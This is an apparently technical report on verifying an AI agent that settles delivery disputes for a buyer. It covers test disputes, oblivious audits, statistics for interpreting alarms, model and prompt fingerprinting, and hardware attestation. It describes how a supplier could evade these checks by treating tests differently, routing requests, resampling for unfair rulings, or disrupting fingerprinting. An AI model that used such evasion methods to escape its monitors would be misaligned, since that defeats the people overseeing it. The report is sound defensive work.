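The buyer's nearest equivalent to a road test is to score the rulings on its real disputes and compare them with the rulings on its test disputes. Recognizing the tests does not help the supplier here, because ruling more fairly on them creates a gap that the buyer may detect. Suppose the supplier rules unfairly on 15 percent of real disputes but only 5 percent of test disputes. In two probed periods, the buyer would expect 30 unfair rulings in 200 real disputes and 6 in 120 test disputes. If the agent treated both kinds alike, a gap this large would arise only about one time in 100. After one period, the evidence would be inconclusive. The buyer also has to ensure the two sets are comparable, because real disputes may involve weaker evidence than the ones it wrote.

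The buyer can make its probes look more like real business. Zhu and colleagues built their rank-based test around ordinary user questions partly for this reason, and Carder and colleagues suggested "surprise" driving cycles for emissions tests. In the delivery contract, a convincing test dispute requires the buyer to claim damage to a real shipment that arrived undamaged. This could be fraud unless the supplier has agreed in advance that some claims will be tests and that the buyer will return any money it receives from them. Each test also takes staff time to prepare and loses much of its value once the supplier learns it was a test, so the buyer could reveal its test disputes only to the arbitrator, instead of to the supplier after every period.

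An auditor can also hide its questions inside a larger set. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that a provider that knows the questions may need to falsify only a few answers. With 400 questions divided equally between two groups, changing two answers can hide a difference of one percentage point. In their protocol, the provider answers a much larger set of questions and commits to the answers. The auditor then retrieves the answers it wants through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that prevents the provider from learning which ones it took.

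The auditor's sample includes a few verification questions whose true answers it already knows, for instance because it asked them earlier as an ordinary user. If the provider falsifies m of n answers, the auditor has k verification questions, and each has a probability q of going unrecognized, the chance of catching the provider is

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

With two false answers among 400, five verification questions and q at 0.8, the chance of detection is only 2 percent. Godinot and colleagues calculated that hiding the sample roughly doubles the chance of detection. For a model that predicts reoffending, it rose from 20 to 37 percent with ten verification questions and from 68 to 90 percent with 50. On a hate-speech dataset where one group was very small, it rose only from 1.5 to 2.8 percent, even with 50.

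These calculations assume that the provider tries to hide half of its unfairness and wants to be fairly sure of passing. Since it doesn't know the sample, it removes all of the unfairness from the larger set, which means falsifying twice the share of answers. A provider that accepted a higher risk of failing could falsify fewer, and the gain would shrink. The provider also knows that the whole set is a test, so only the verification questions compare its test answers with its ordinary ones.

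The buyer could get such a comparison through an unrelated party, such as another customer who submits similar disputes under its own name. This works well if the supplier has retuned the agent for everyone but is watching for probes from this buyer. If the supplier retuned it only for this buyer, the other customer will get fair rulings, and the buyer has to look for a difference between those rulings and its own. The other customer will want payment, and its contract may forbid sharing rulings.

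Pooling records from many customers helps most with changes that are small or affect rare cases. Ten buyers with 20 disputes a week each could detect a fall in fair rulings from 95 to 93 percent in about six weeks, instead of the 61 weeks one buyer would need, if the supplier made the same change for all of them. Fifty buyers with one very large dispute a year each could detect the rule about large sums after the second ruling that followed it, probably within a few weeks, though by then two of them would have lost their disputes.

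Pooling can also hide a change aimed at one customer. If the supplier cuts one buyer's rate of fair rulings from 95 to 85 percent and leaves nine others alone, the pooled rate falls only to 94 percent. The pooled test then takes about 23 weeks to detect the change, while the affected buyer's own test would take a little over three weeks. The group should therefore run both tests. Its members may be competitors who don't want to reveal their shipping costs to one another, and competition law may restrict what they can share. They would probably need an independent body to hold the records. Two states in a standoff may have nobody to pool with.

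Finally, the contract can forbid the supplier to handle test disputes differently from real ones. An internal message about giving tests special treatment would then be enough to prove a breach. Without the ban, the buyer has to show that particular rulings were unfair, and the supplier can defend each of them separately. The contract can also let an arbitrator inspect the supplier's logs whenever test and real rulings diverge. However, a ban does not make the practice easier to detect, and companies have broken such rules before. According to Carder and colleagues, the EPA had already sued Volkswagen over defeat devices in 1974, and the company settled for $120,000.

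## After an alarm: telling retuning from an innocent change

An alarm is evidence that the agent's rulings have changed, but not of who changed them or why. Suppose the supplier in the delivery contract rents its model from a hosting company, and the buyer tests the agent once a month. At the rate from the survey of commercial endpoints, 0.86 changes a year, there is about a 7 percent chance of an innocent change in any month. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance that the supplier retunes the agent, that the test catches either kind of change 90 percent of the time, and that it raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the months without a change. In 1,000 such months, the buyer would expect:

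- 70 months with an innocent change, 63 of which raise an alarm
- 10 months with retuning, 9 of which raise an alarm
- 920 months with no change, about 9 of which raise an alarm

Only 9 of these 81 alarms come from retuning. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

P(retuning | alarm) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.07 × 0.9 + 0.92 × 0.01) ≈ 11 percent

Each row of this table changes one assumption and keeps the others.

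| Changed assumption | Chance that an alarm means retuning |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| 2.2 innocent changes a year, the survey's rate for Fireworks | 5% |
| 0.4 innocent changes a year, its rate for xAI | 19% |
| No innocent changes | 48% |
| 0.1% monthly chance of retuning | 1% |
| 5% monthly chance of retuning | 39% |
| 5% false alarms | 8% |
| No false alarms | 12.5% |
| Test catches only 10% of innocent changes | 36% |

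Eliminating false alarms barely helps, because most alarms come from real changes. The result depends mainly on how often suppliers retune and how often innocent changes happen, and both rates are uncertain. Chauvin and colleagues could not distinguish new infrastructure from a new model, so some of the changes in their survey may have been deliberate. The 1 percent retuning rate is a guess. In the inspection game without announced probing, the supplier retuned in 5 percent of five-week periods, which would put the chance that an alarm means retuning nearer 39 percent.

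A more sensitive test can also give weaker evidence of bad faith. Logprob tracking detects nearly every server update, while a test of the buyer's share of the cost doesn't respond to updates that leave decisions unchanged. This is why the value in the last row is so much higher than in the first.

### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Random sampling makes an unchanged agent's rulings vary, but its answers to identical requests can differ even at temperature zero, which removes the sampling. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that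 this affects language models because graphics chips (GPUs) add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary. Higher precision reduces the differences but does not guarantee identical answers.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes the explanation that Horace He and others at Thinking Machines Lab gave in 2025 for why the order of the additions changes from one request to the next. Servers process several customers' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip groups its additions. The same batch may give the same result every time, but the buyer's request is processed in a different batch each time. The resulting rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then diverge.

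Different hardware can have large effects too. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who ran models in 12 configurations with different GPU types, numbers of GPUs and batch sizes, always choosing the most probable token. Accuracy on a set of competition math problems varied by up to 9 percent, and output length by up to 9,000 tokens. Models that reason before answering diverged on essentially every problem within about 100 tokens. A supplier could therefore set off an alarm just by moving an unchanged model to new chips.

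Providers can remove the batch effects, but doing so adds overhead. Thinking Machines Lab wrote versions of the main computing routines whose results do not depend on batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Qwen3-8B then gave identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs, but the initial implementation cut throughput by about 61.5 percent. *Accelerating the Mitigation* reports a slowdown of about 20 percent, but only for matrix multiplication, one of the operations involved. Another project, LLM-42, keeps the fast routines, checks the output and redoes any part that fails. Its overhead depends mostly on how much traffic must be reproducible. Neither method ensures that different GPU architectures give the same output.

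With reproducible inference, the buyer could replace a statistical test with a direct comparison. It would send the same dispute at temperature zero, or with the same random seed, and check whether the text matched. Any difference would show that the model, its input or the computing platform had changed. The baseline would have to include the GPU type and the routines used, or the supplier could blame any mismatch on new hardware.

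### Five checks, in order

The buyer can do the first four checks without alerting the supplier.

The buyer should repeat the test on new disputes, without reusing the rulings that raised the alarm, and spread them over several days and times of day because server load varies. An unchanged agent will raise another false alarm only 1 percent of the time, so a second alarm nearly rules out chance. But it only raises the probability of retuning from 11 to 12 percent, because an innocent change would also show up again. If the second test raises no alarm, the first may have been a false alarm, a temporary fault may have ended, or the supplier may have switched back.

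As a control, the buyer can open its own account with the hosting company and send the same questions to the same base model every month. If the control shifts at the same time as the agent, the provider probably caused the change. The buyer has to start this when it signs the contract, because the control also needs a baseline.

Two routes to the same model can be similar enough for this comparison. Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with the same models on OpenAI's own service, and their tool-choice test found no difference in any pair. The control should still use the supplier's platform and region, since Anthropic's 2025 routing error affected some platforms far more than others.

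A supplier could also retune its agent on the day of a provider's update and blame the provider. The buyer can check for this by giving the control similar instructions to the agent's and comparing how much each one shifts. If unfair rulings rise from 5 to 7 percent on the control and from 5 to 15 percent on the agent, the update probably explains only two of the agent's ten points.

If the supplier runs its own servers, the buyer can't detect changes to them through an account elsewhere. The contract could require the supplier to run the public version of the model on the same machines and let the buyer query it. But the supplier also controls that copy and could alter it to make retuning look like an innocent change.

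The buyer should compare the model name, system fingerprint and input token count with the values it saved at the start, for both the agent and the control. A difference in both suggests a provider update, while a difference in the agent alone suggests a change by the supplier. The buyer should also check the provider's changelog for a matching date.

**The direction of the shift is evidence of its cause.** Retuning for profit should move money toward the supplier, while an innocent change is about as likely to favor the buyer as the supplier. A shift in the supplier's favor therefore roughly doubles the odds of retuning. Three separate alarms for such shifts would multiply the odds by about eight if their causes were unrelated. The pattern of changes is also evidence, because a new chip would probably affect the wording of all rulings, whereas an instruction to seek more money might affect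 only large claims. But the direction is a poor guide if the supplier's motive is unclear, for instance because it secretly softened a tough agent to save a deal.

The buyer should ask what changed, when, and who changed it, and ask the supplier to open the relevant committed files in the baseline. An explanation is more convincing if the buyer can test it. For example, if the supplier blames a harness update, it can restore the old version for a day while the buyer reruns its disputes. An honest supplier may not know the answer at first. Anthropic needed weeks to disentangle three overlapping changes to Claude Code, even with full access to its own systems.

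The next table shows how the probability of retuning changes with each of these checks, leaving out the metadata. It assumes that four out of five innocent changes come from the provider, and that half of the suppliers who had retuned would either refuse to open their files or open them and reveal a mismatch, compared with one in 20 of those who had not.

| Finding | Chance of this finding after retuning | Chance after an innocent change | Probability of retuning so far |
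|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm | 90% | 90% | 11% |
| Second alarm | 90% | 90% | 12% |
| Control did not shift | 93% | 27% | 33% |
| Rulings moved in the supplier's favor | nearly 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Refusal or mismatch | 50% | 5% | 91% |

If the supplier opened its files and they matched, the last figure would be about 34 percent instead of 91. It would not fall to zero, because the supplier might not be running those files.

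Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that the findings are independent given the cause, and they may not be. For example, a security patch to the supplier's own servers could make the agent stricter with claims and leave the control untouched, and the supplier might refuse to discuss the patch for security reasons.

### Identifying the kind of change

Knowing which part of the agent changed lets a buyer ask the supplier more specific questions. It also helps the buyer tell a breach, such as a new prompt, from a server update that the contract allows.

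**A different model.** Asking a model for its name is unreliable. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) reports that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini claimed to be GPT-4. The paper's tool sends eight queries, including a question about who created the model, a harmful request that it should refuse and a sentence that mixes languages. A classifier then identifies the model from the replies. It chose the correct one of 42 versions 95.3 percent of the time, and about 90 percent with only three queries. For models that were absent from its training but had a stored signature, accuracy was 81 percent.

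Pasquini and colleagues trained the classifier on each model under 75 configurations of system prompt, sampling settings and surrounding software so that it would ignore these differences. A match with the announced model therefore doesn't rule out a new prompt or light fine-tuning. The classifier was least accurate on Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85 percent, mostly because it confused the model with fine-tuned versions such as Smaug.

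Heavier fine-tuning may also lead the tool to name the wrong model. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested whether LLMmap could trace 22 models to their parent models. LLMmap ranked the right parent first in five cases and among the top three in 11. If LLMmap names an unexpected model, the buyer should confirm the result another way before alleging a swap.

A principal can also interfere with the tool. When Pasquini and colleagues swapped in another model's replies wherever the original reply mentioned a model's name or refused a request, the tool's accuracy fell by more than half. Switching to other types of question restored comparable accuracy. The tool's eight standard questions would also stand out among messages to an agent that only settles delivery disputes.

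**A different system prompt.** *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts Prompt Detective, a method Levin and colleagues designed to show whether a service uses a known prompt. The tester collects several replies to each question from the service and from a reference, then converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The tester averages the lists for each side and applies a permutation test to the similarity of the averages.

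Kröger and Barkett used this to detect political and religious bias added to prompts. Some prompts told the model to believe a conspiracy theory but not mention it, and the questions were about politics in general. The test was right in 95 to 100 percent of cases with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including one case that used the real Grok 4 prompt and an altered copy. Across all the experiments, it missed 10 of 454 changed prompts and falsely flagged 5 of 196 unchanged ones.

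The method detects differences whether or not they are harmful, so even a typing error in the prompt can set it off. Kröger and Barkett suggest also analysing what positions the replies take. In the delivery contract, an arbitrator who held the committed prompt could run it on a copy of the model, compare the rulings with the agent's, and then compare the two sets of cost shares.

Small style edits can be just as misleading. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 288,000 responses from four model families to test whether a prompt's owner could recognize copies of it. The choice of prompt explained 24.4 percent of the variation in outputs, and on the same model their method had an AUC of 0.876. The method still worked when the prompt was reworded. But on a task with short, structured answers, adding one sentence that asked for a formal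 tone cut the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547, barely better than guessing. An agent given a harmless new instruction about tone might therefore look as if it had an entirely new prompt.

**A different serving platform.** Numerical results tend to repeat on the same platform but differ slightly between platforms, so the pattern of differences can reveal the hardware. According to Chauvin and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues used this in 2024 to identify the hardware and software that a model runs on. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests that an attacker could also use it to learn a provider's batch size or load. An arbitrator could use such methods to check a supplier's claim that it had only moved to new chips. The buyer probably could not, because it sees only finished rulings at temperature 1.

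**A mixture of models.** A router may send only some requests to another model. Zhu and colleagues allow for routing that depends on the prompt and even on earlier requests, so the buyer should not assume the diverted disputes are a random sample. The buyer can sort the rulings by amount, product and date, and check whether some groups match the baseline while others don't.

Detection also depends on the share of requests diverted. The word-count test of Dima and colleagues could detect shifts of 2 or 3 percentage points in a mixture, but only with thousands of texts. The tool-choice test needs far fewer requests but is less sensitive. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini for a random share of requests, the test detected the replacement if the cheaper model answered at least 60 percent, but not if it answered half.

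**Disagreement between tests.** Tests that miss different kinds of change are more useful together. Wang and colleagues examined nine OpenRouter endpoints, five of which reported more input tokens than expected, a sign of hidden instructions. Model Equality Testing, which compares text, flagged all five. The tool-choice test flagged only the one with 25 extra tokens, and not the four with up to seven. When only the text test raises an alarm, a small prompt change or a formatting difference is a likely cause. When both do, the buyer should suspect a new model or a substantial new prompt. This evidence is only suggestive, because none of the providers disclosed what it was running.

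### How much proof to require

Wang and colleagues caution that a rejection by their test does not prove misconduct, since the serving configuration can also affect tool choice. They advise auditors to consider a rejection alongside the provider's documentation and other evidence. How much more evidence the buyer needs depends on what it plans to do.

Suppose a retuned agent costs the buyer 25 units per five-week period, as in the inspection game, and ten periods remain. Leaving the contract costs the buyer 150 units and would save it 250 if the supplier has retuned the agent, so leaving is worthwhile only if the probability of retuning is above 150/250, or 60 percent. A human review of the rulings might cost 2 units per period and prevent the loss of 25, so it is worthwhile if that probability is above 8 percent. On the figures in the table, one alarm justifies the review, but only the refusal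 to open the files justifies leaving.

This calculation includes only the buyer's costs. With the original assumptions, an honest supplier has a 7.2 percent chance of an alarm each month and an 83 percent chance of at least one in a two-year contract. If every alarm triggered the penalty of 40 units, the supplier would lose an average of about 69 units over the contract for changes it did not make or that did no harm. A supplier that foresaw this would raise its prices or refuse to announce any rules for its agent.

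The contract can reduce the problem by treating whether the agent changed and whether there was bad faith as separate questions. The baseline already lets the buyer leave after certain changes, whatever the reason. The supplier can also correct unfair rulings without admitting anything. The arbitrator would then have to find bad faith only before imposing the penalty, and could require a much higher probability of bad faith to do so.

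Counterparts can act in bad faith too. A buyer that regrets its concessions could run many tests, report only the one that raised an alarm and use it as an excuse to leave. Buyers should therefore fix their test and threshold in advance, give them to the arbitrator under seal and keep every output with its date.

Two rival states may have no arbitrator. If one wrongly accuses the other of altering its announced response to border incidents, the accused may see the charge as a pretext and abandon the announced response. After an alarm, the state that detected it could suspend future concessions while it asks for an explanation, because it can resume them if the alarm turns out to have an innocent cause.

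## Hardware attestation that ties outputs to recorded weights

If the supplier in the delivery contract opens its committed files after an alarm and they match the baseline, the buyer still can't tell whether the agent was running on those files. Hardware attestation mostly solves this problem. A processor signs a statement about the code and data it has loaded, and the buyer checks the signature remotely. Every ruling can come with such a statement, so the supplier gains nothing by recognizing test disputes.

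### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that other software on the machine can't read or alter. Phones use TEEs to guard cryptographic keys and check fingerprints or faces, and cloud companies sell them to businesses as "confidential computing", according to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026).

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, list three main properties of a TEE. Isolation keeps outside software, including the operating system, away from the program inside. Protected memory means that the hardware encrypts the program's data and guards it against modification. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere confirm that a particular program is running in a genuine TEE. It works as follows:

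1. The chip holds a secret signing key that never leaves it. The manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The hardware hashes the program's code. This hash is called the measurement.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the measurement and the nonce together: σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce).
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the measurement and the nonce with the values it expects.

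Early TEEs had too little protected memory for large models. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV, protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Some NVIDIA GPUs also have a confidential mode, so the protected area can include the chip that does most of a model's arithmetic.

A measurement identifies a program but does not show what it does, so the buyer needs an arbitrator to read the source code, build the program from it and confirm that its hash matches the measurement.

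### One attested ruling, step by step

Duddu and He designed their system for parties who want a model to answer questions about data that they won't show each other. Its chain of signatures also suits a delegate. In the version for a delegate, the supplier runs the agent's harness, weights and system prompt inside a TEE. The function h is SHA-256, and every signature also covers the buyer's nonce and a label for the type of statement.

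1. At startup, the program inside the TEE hashes the weights, including any that LoRA fine-tuning has added. It keeps the result, h_M, for all later rulings.
2. The buyer submits a dispute, x, with a nonce.
3. The TEE signs the hash of the weights: σ_M = Sign(h_M).
4. It hashes and signs the dispute: σ_in = Sign(h(x)).
5. The model reads the system prompt, π, and the dispute, and produces the ruling, y.
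6. The TEE signs a hash that joins everything: σ_inf = Sign(h(π, σ_in, σ_M, y)).
7. The supplier sends the buyer the ruling and the signatures.

The buyer first checks that the signatures come from genuine hardware. For Duddu and He's equipment, this means following one chain of certificates to Intel and another to NVIDIA. *PAL*M* (2026), an earlier system for attesting facts about models, likewise combines a signed report from the processor with one from the GPU. The buyer needs both because the processor's report alone would not cover the GPU, which runs the model.

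Each part of the chain blocks a different way of cheating. Without the manufacturer's certificate, the supplier could generate its own key and sign anything. Without the measurement of the code, it could write a program that hashes the announced weights and then runs others. Protected memory stops the supplier from changing the weights after the program has hashed them. The nonce stops it from sending a genuine March report with a June ruling.

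The hash of the dispute reveals whether the supplier removed the buyer's photographs before the model processed them, and the hash of the output reveals whether it edited the ruling afterward. Step 6 includes the earlier signatures, so the supplier can't combine a report about the announced model with a ruling from a different one. Otherwise, it could keep an attested copy of the agent idle while a retuned agent decided the disputes.

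*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) tests a similar link in a small simulation. It adds a hash of the agent's output and a fresh nonce to the data that a security chip signs. Altering the model's measurement caused the check to mark the evidence as contested, and an attacker could not substitute another output without invalidating the signature.

The supplier's system prompt is confidential, so the buyer can't recompute a hash of it in step 6. Duddu and He assume that the prompt's owner publishes a commitment to it. For the delivery contract, the program could compute the salted hash from the baseline and use it in step 6 in place of the prompt. The buyer already has that value, so it could recompute the final hash without reading the prompt.

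### What the buyer compares

| Value | What the buyer expects | Quiet changes it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement of the program | The hash of harness 4.2, with its tools and sampling settings | Altered harness, added router, changed tool code, different temperature |
| Hash of the weights | Entry 1 of the baseline | Fine-tuning, a different model, lower precision |
| Hash of the system prompt | Entry 2 of the baseline | Any edit to the prompt |
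| Hash of the input | The buyer's own copy of the dispute | Missing photographs, planted notes |
| Hash of the output | The ruling it received | A ruling edited after the model wrote it |
| Nonce | The number it sent | An old report |

These comparisons are exact, so they are much more sensitive than a statistical test. Light fine-tuning with LoRA was the hardest change for the output tests to detect, but it changes the hash of the weights just as replacing the model does. If the supplier added a rule after the baseline that affects only disputes over $200,000, the comparison would also detect it at once, even if no such dispute had arisen. Random variation in the rulings causes no false alarms.

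However, a harmless edit also changes the hash completely. A security patch to the harness produces a new measurement, and the buyer can't tell from the old and new measurements whether the patch fixed a fault or added a router. The baseline allows security patches without notice, but with attestation the supplier would have to show each one to the arbitrator, who could then approve the new measurement.

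Attestation also can't show that the baseline was fair. If the supplier's original weights or harness already contained the rule about large disputes, every report would match the baseline.

The contract should treat a missing report as a breach. Otherwise, the supplier could send most disputes to the attested agent, send a few to a retuned one and blame a technical fault for the missing reports. A system can also block a changed agent instead of reporting it. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a design in which a monitor compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with approved values before each run, and refuses the request if anything differs. The monitor runs these checks in ordinary software without signed reports, so a buyer could not rely on them when the supplier controls the monitor.

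### Changes outside the measurement

An attestation report covers only what the program hashes, and a standard report on a virtual machine may cover little more than its starting software. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs agents on phones and similar devices while keeping the models and prompts secret. Each component starts from a public software image, and the hardware signs a report on that image. The component's owner sends the private model, prompt or agent code over an encrypted connection only after the report is signed.

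This order makes sense when the owner wants to protect its secrets from the device. In the delivery contract, though, the owner is the supplier, which is the party suspected of making undisclosed changes. It could send in the announced prompt on Monday and a harsher one on Tuesday, and the report on the public image would be the same both days. The program therefore has to hash whatever it receives after startup and include those hashes in its reports, as Duddu and He's program does with the weights and prompt.

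Tools are harder to cover. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that an agent can pass attestation and still silently acquire new tools. The baseline could prevent this by fixing the tool list inside the measured program. But the supplier's delivery-record lookup depends on a database outside the TEE. If someone deletes the carrier's admission of delay, the announced agent will rule on a false record even though every hash in the report matches.

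Duddu and He's system includes a partial remedy. The owner of a database publishes a Merkle root for all its records. The TEE then reads every record in a fixed order and signs the root together with the number of records it read, which shows that it skipped or replaced none. This would stop the supplier from hiding from the agent any record the root covers. It would not help if the supplier had left the admission out before publishing the root, so the carrier should sign its own messages or publish the root itself.

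The scan also takes time, because the model reads every record for each batch of questions, at two to three seconds per record in their tests. That is practical for the dozen messages about one shipment, but not for a year of deliveries.

Memory raises the same problem as the prompt. The baseline allows no memory between disputes, so the measured program should have no way to load old notes. If a later agreement allows memory, the report needs hashes of the notes from before and after each ruling. The buyer can then check that each dispute starts with the notes from the end of the previous one.

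Any component that alters the ruling after the model writes it needs its own signature. Otherwise, a supplier could add a "tone editor" after its agent and use it to change 50 percent to 70. Duddu and He's system uses a second model to look for leaked secrets and a third to rewrite any answer that contains them. The TEE signs each model's output separately and links it to the answer that model received.

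An agent may also ask other agents for help. In the *Agent Trust Infrastructure* simulation, the monitor does not check agents in other offices or companies that later receive a request. If the supplier's agent asks an outside damage assessor's agent for an opinion, the buyer needs an attestation report from that agent too. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes a design that places several agents in one protected virtual machine and combines their hashes into a single attested identity. This works only if the assessor agrees to run its agent in that machine.

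A supplier that rents its model can attest the harness, but the weights are on the provider's servers, so the supplier needs the provider to issue attestation reports as well. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* calls the absence of a TEE "the dominant case for cloud-hosted LLM APIs". The supplier could instead run an open-weight model on a rented confidential machine.

### Running the announced agent until it gives the right answer

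A supplier can also cheat without changing the announced agent, because at temperature 1 the agent gives different rulings on the same dispute. Suppose it rules against the buyer one time in 20 on a particular dispute. The supplier can run it repeatedly, discard the fair rulings and send the first unfair one with a report in which every value is genuine. This takes 20 attempts on average, or about a minute at the two to three seconds per answer that Duddu and He measured for models of 7 to 9 billion weights.

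In the simulation in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, the signature ties an output to a particular machine state but does not show that the model could have produced only that output for the given input. A third party cannot rerun the model and expect the same text.

The measured program could stop the supplier from choosing among rulings by computing its random numbers from a hash of the buyer's nonce and the dispute. With reproducible inference, running the agent again would then produce the same ruling. The supplier could add a space to the dispute to get different random numbers, but the hash of the input would no longer match that of the buyer's copy. Having the program refuse to use the same nonce twice is a weaker solution, because the supplier might restart the machine to erase its record of used nonces.

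### Costs and availability

Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services all offer TEEs that can run large models with GPU support, according to Duddu and He. Much of the research and commercial interest in TEEs concerns secrecy. *Proof-of-Guardrail* cites 2025 work from Anthropic among efforts to run models in TEEs to keep inputs and weights private. Other research uses TEEs to certify a model's accuracy, fairness or safety scores. Attesting rulings for a counterpart would require the same hardware but a different report, one that includes the hashes in the baseline.

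Signing adds very little time. Duddu and He tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and an Intel processor. Hashing the weights once at startup took 58 to 65 seconds. Afterward, hashing and hardware signatures added 0.02 to 0.18 percent to the running time. These percentages are especially small because each run also included many seconds of checks by other models. In one of their three applications, which had two parties, hashing and signing added about 10 milliseconds per party.

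Creating a second signing key inside the TEE reduced the overhead by a further factor of 13 to 24. The chip signs one report confirming that key, and the program then uses the key to sign later answers. At 20 disputes a week, the buyer could insist on a full hardware signature each time.

Running a model in confidential mode adds more overhead than signing does, and estimates of that overhead vary widely. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared runs with and without confidential mode on the same machine. Throughput fell by about 1 to 3 percent with careful configuration, but by 30 to 40 percent with standard software. They attributed the loss to a fixed overhead for each operation on the host computer, which matters less when the server handles many requests together, and to encrypted traffic between GPUs, which affects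 models that need several of them. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so the low figure deserves independent confirmation.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured throughput losses of 11.5 to 20.2 percent on a single GPU when several requests ran at once, and advises operators to measure each model separately. Duddu and He cite this benchmark, among others, for overheads below 7 percent, but its losses with simultaneous requests were higher. The supplier in the delivery contract could easily absorb even the largest loss, because its agent decides roughly three disputes a day. A company whose delegate negotiates with thousands of customers at once would notice a 20 percent loss.

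#### Checking an ordinary GPU from a TEE

Many companies own GPUs without a confidential mode. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriAttn, which lets an untrusted GPU do the heavy calculations while a TEE on the main processor checks the results. VeriAttn focuses on attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the ones before it. Attention mostly involves multiplying large matrices (tables of numbers).

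Checking a matrix product is much cheaper than computing it. Suppose the GPU multiplies

A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8]

and returns C = [19 22; 43 50], where semicolons separate the rows. The TEE has secretly picked two random numbers, say w = (1, 2). It computes Bw = (17, 23), then A(Bw) = (63, 143), and compares this with Cw, which is also (63, 143). If the GPU had returned 51 instead of 50, the second number would have been 145. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the full product takes a billion multiplications and the check takes three million.

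The supplier must not learn w. If it knew that w was (1, 2), it could raise 43 by 2 and lower 50 by 1, and the errors would cancel. The TEE keeps w in protected memory and can repeat the check with other random numbers.

Attention also uses exponentials, which this trick can't check. To check them, Chen and colleagues use the fact that a product of exponentials equals the exponential of a sum. The TEE raises the GPU's answers in each row to secret whole-number powers, multiplies them together, takes one logarithm and compares it with the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its secret power.

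GPUs round their results, so VeriAttn has to accept small errors, up to twice the largest seen in honest runs. In tests on a model with 14 billion weights, it caught all 1,000 faults injected for each type of check and never rejected an honest result. The faults were random changes of about 1 percent or more. A supplier would try to spread many smaller changes across the calculation, and the tests did not include that.

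VeriAttn produced the first token of its reply to a 6,000-token prompt 2.60 to 3.38 times as fast as an earlier method of splitting the work between a TEE and a GPU, and it wrote 10,000 tokens 3.86 to 5.42 times as fast. It was roughly a hundred times as fast as zkLLM, which proves results by cryptography alone. None of these comparisons is with an unprotected GPU, so they don't show how much the protection slows the model down.

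#### Attestation on small devices

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, address phones and similar devices, whose TEEs are too small to hold a large model. The device's maker puts a secret pattern in every layer of the model. While the model runs normally, the TEE regularly copies in a few randomly chosen layers and checks their patterns. If a pattern is wrong, the TEE blocks the model. The checks slowed the generation of each token by 8.3 to 9.3 percent on average, while running the whole model inside the TEE made it several times slower.

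If a model has M layers, an attacker has altered t of them, and the TEE checks k in each round, the chance of escaping r rounds is

(C(M − t, k) / C(M, k))^r

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 36 layers, four of them altered and four checked, the attacker escapes one round 61 percent of the time. A check takes place every 100 tokens, so after 1,000 tokens the chance of escape is 0.7 percent. If the attacker retunes only one layer, the chance is still about 31 percent. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one model, Llama 3 8B, to test the patterns. All the layers they had changed failed the check.

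The design assumes that the device's operating system is trustworthy, because the operating system helps confirm that the model in use is the one under test. This assumption fails in the delivery contract, where the supplier controls the operating system on its own servers. The patterns also cover only the weights, not the system prompt.

AgenTEE makes weaker assumptions about the machine's software. It puts the agent's harness, its model and any outside applications in separate protected virtual machines, which check each other's reports before exchanging data. It ran less than 5.15 percent slower than ordinary programs on the same computer. But it needs an Arm processor feature that no commercial chip yet offered, so Abdollahi and colleagues ran it on an inexpensive circuit board with a prototype of the feature. Even without protection, a chatbot using a 1-billion-weight model took more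 than four and a half minutes to answer. The results therefore provide little evidence about speed on real products.

### Whom the buyer still has to trust

The buyer has to trust the chip makers, because anyone with access to a manufacturer's signing keys could certify a fake chip. This is a modest requirement for a buyer of delivery services, but two rival states may find it unacceptable, particularly if the manufacturer is based in one of them, since that state could order the company to help it cheat.

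The firmware, the built-in software that manages the protected area, also has to work correctly. In AgenTEE's design, it has about 27,000 lines of code, compared with about 300,000 for the ordinary software it replaces in the trusted part of the system. A smaller program is easier to inspect, but a single serious fault could still let the supplier change a running agent. The buyer should follow the manufacturers' security notices throughout the contract and reject reports from firmware versions with known faults.

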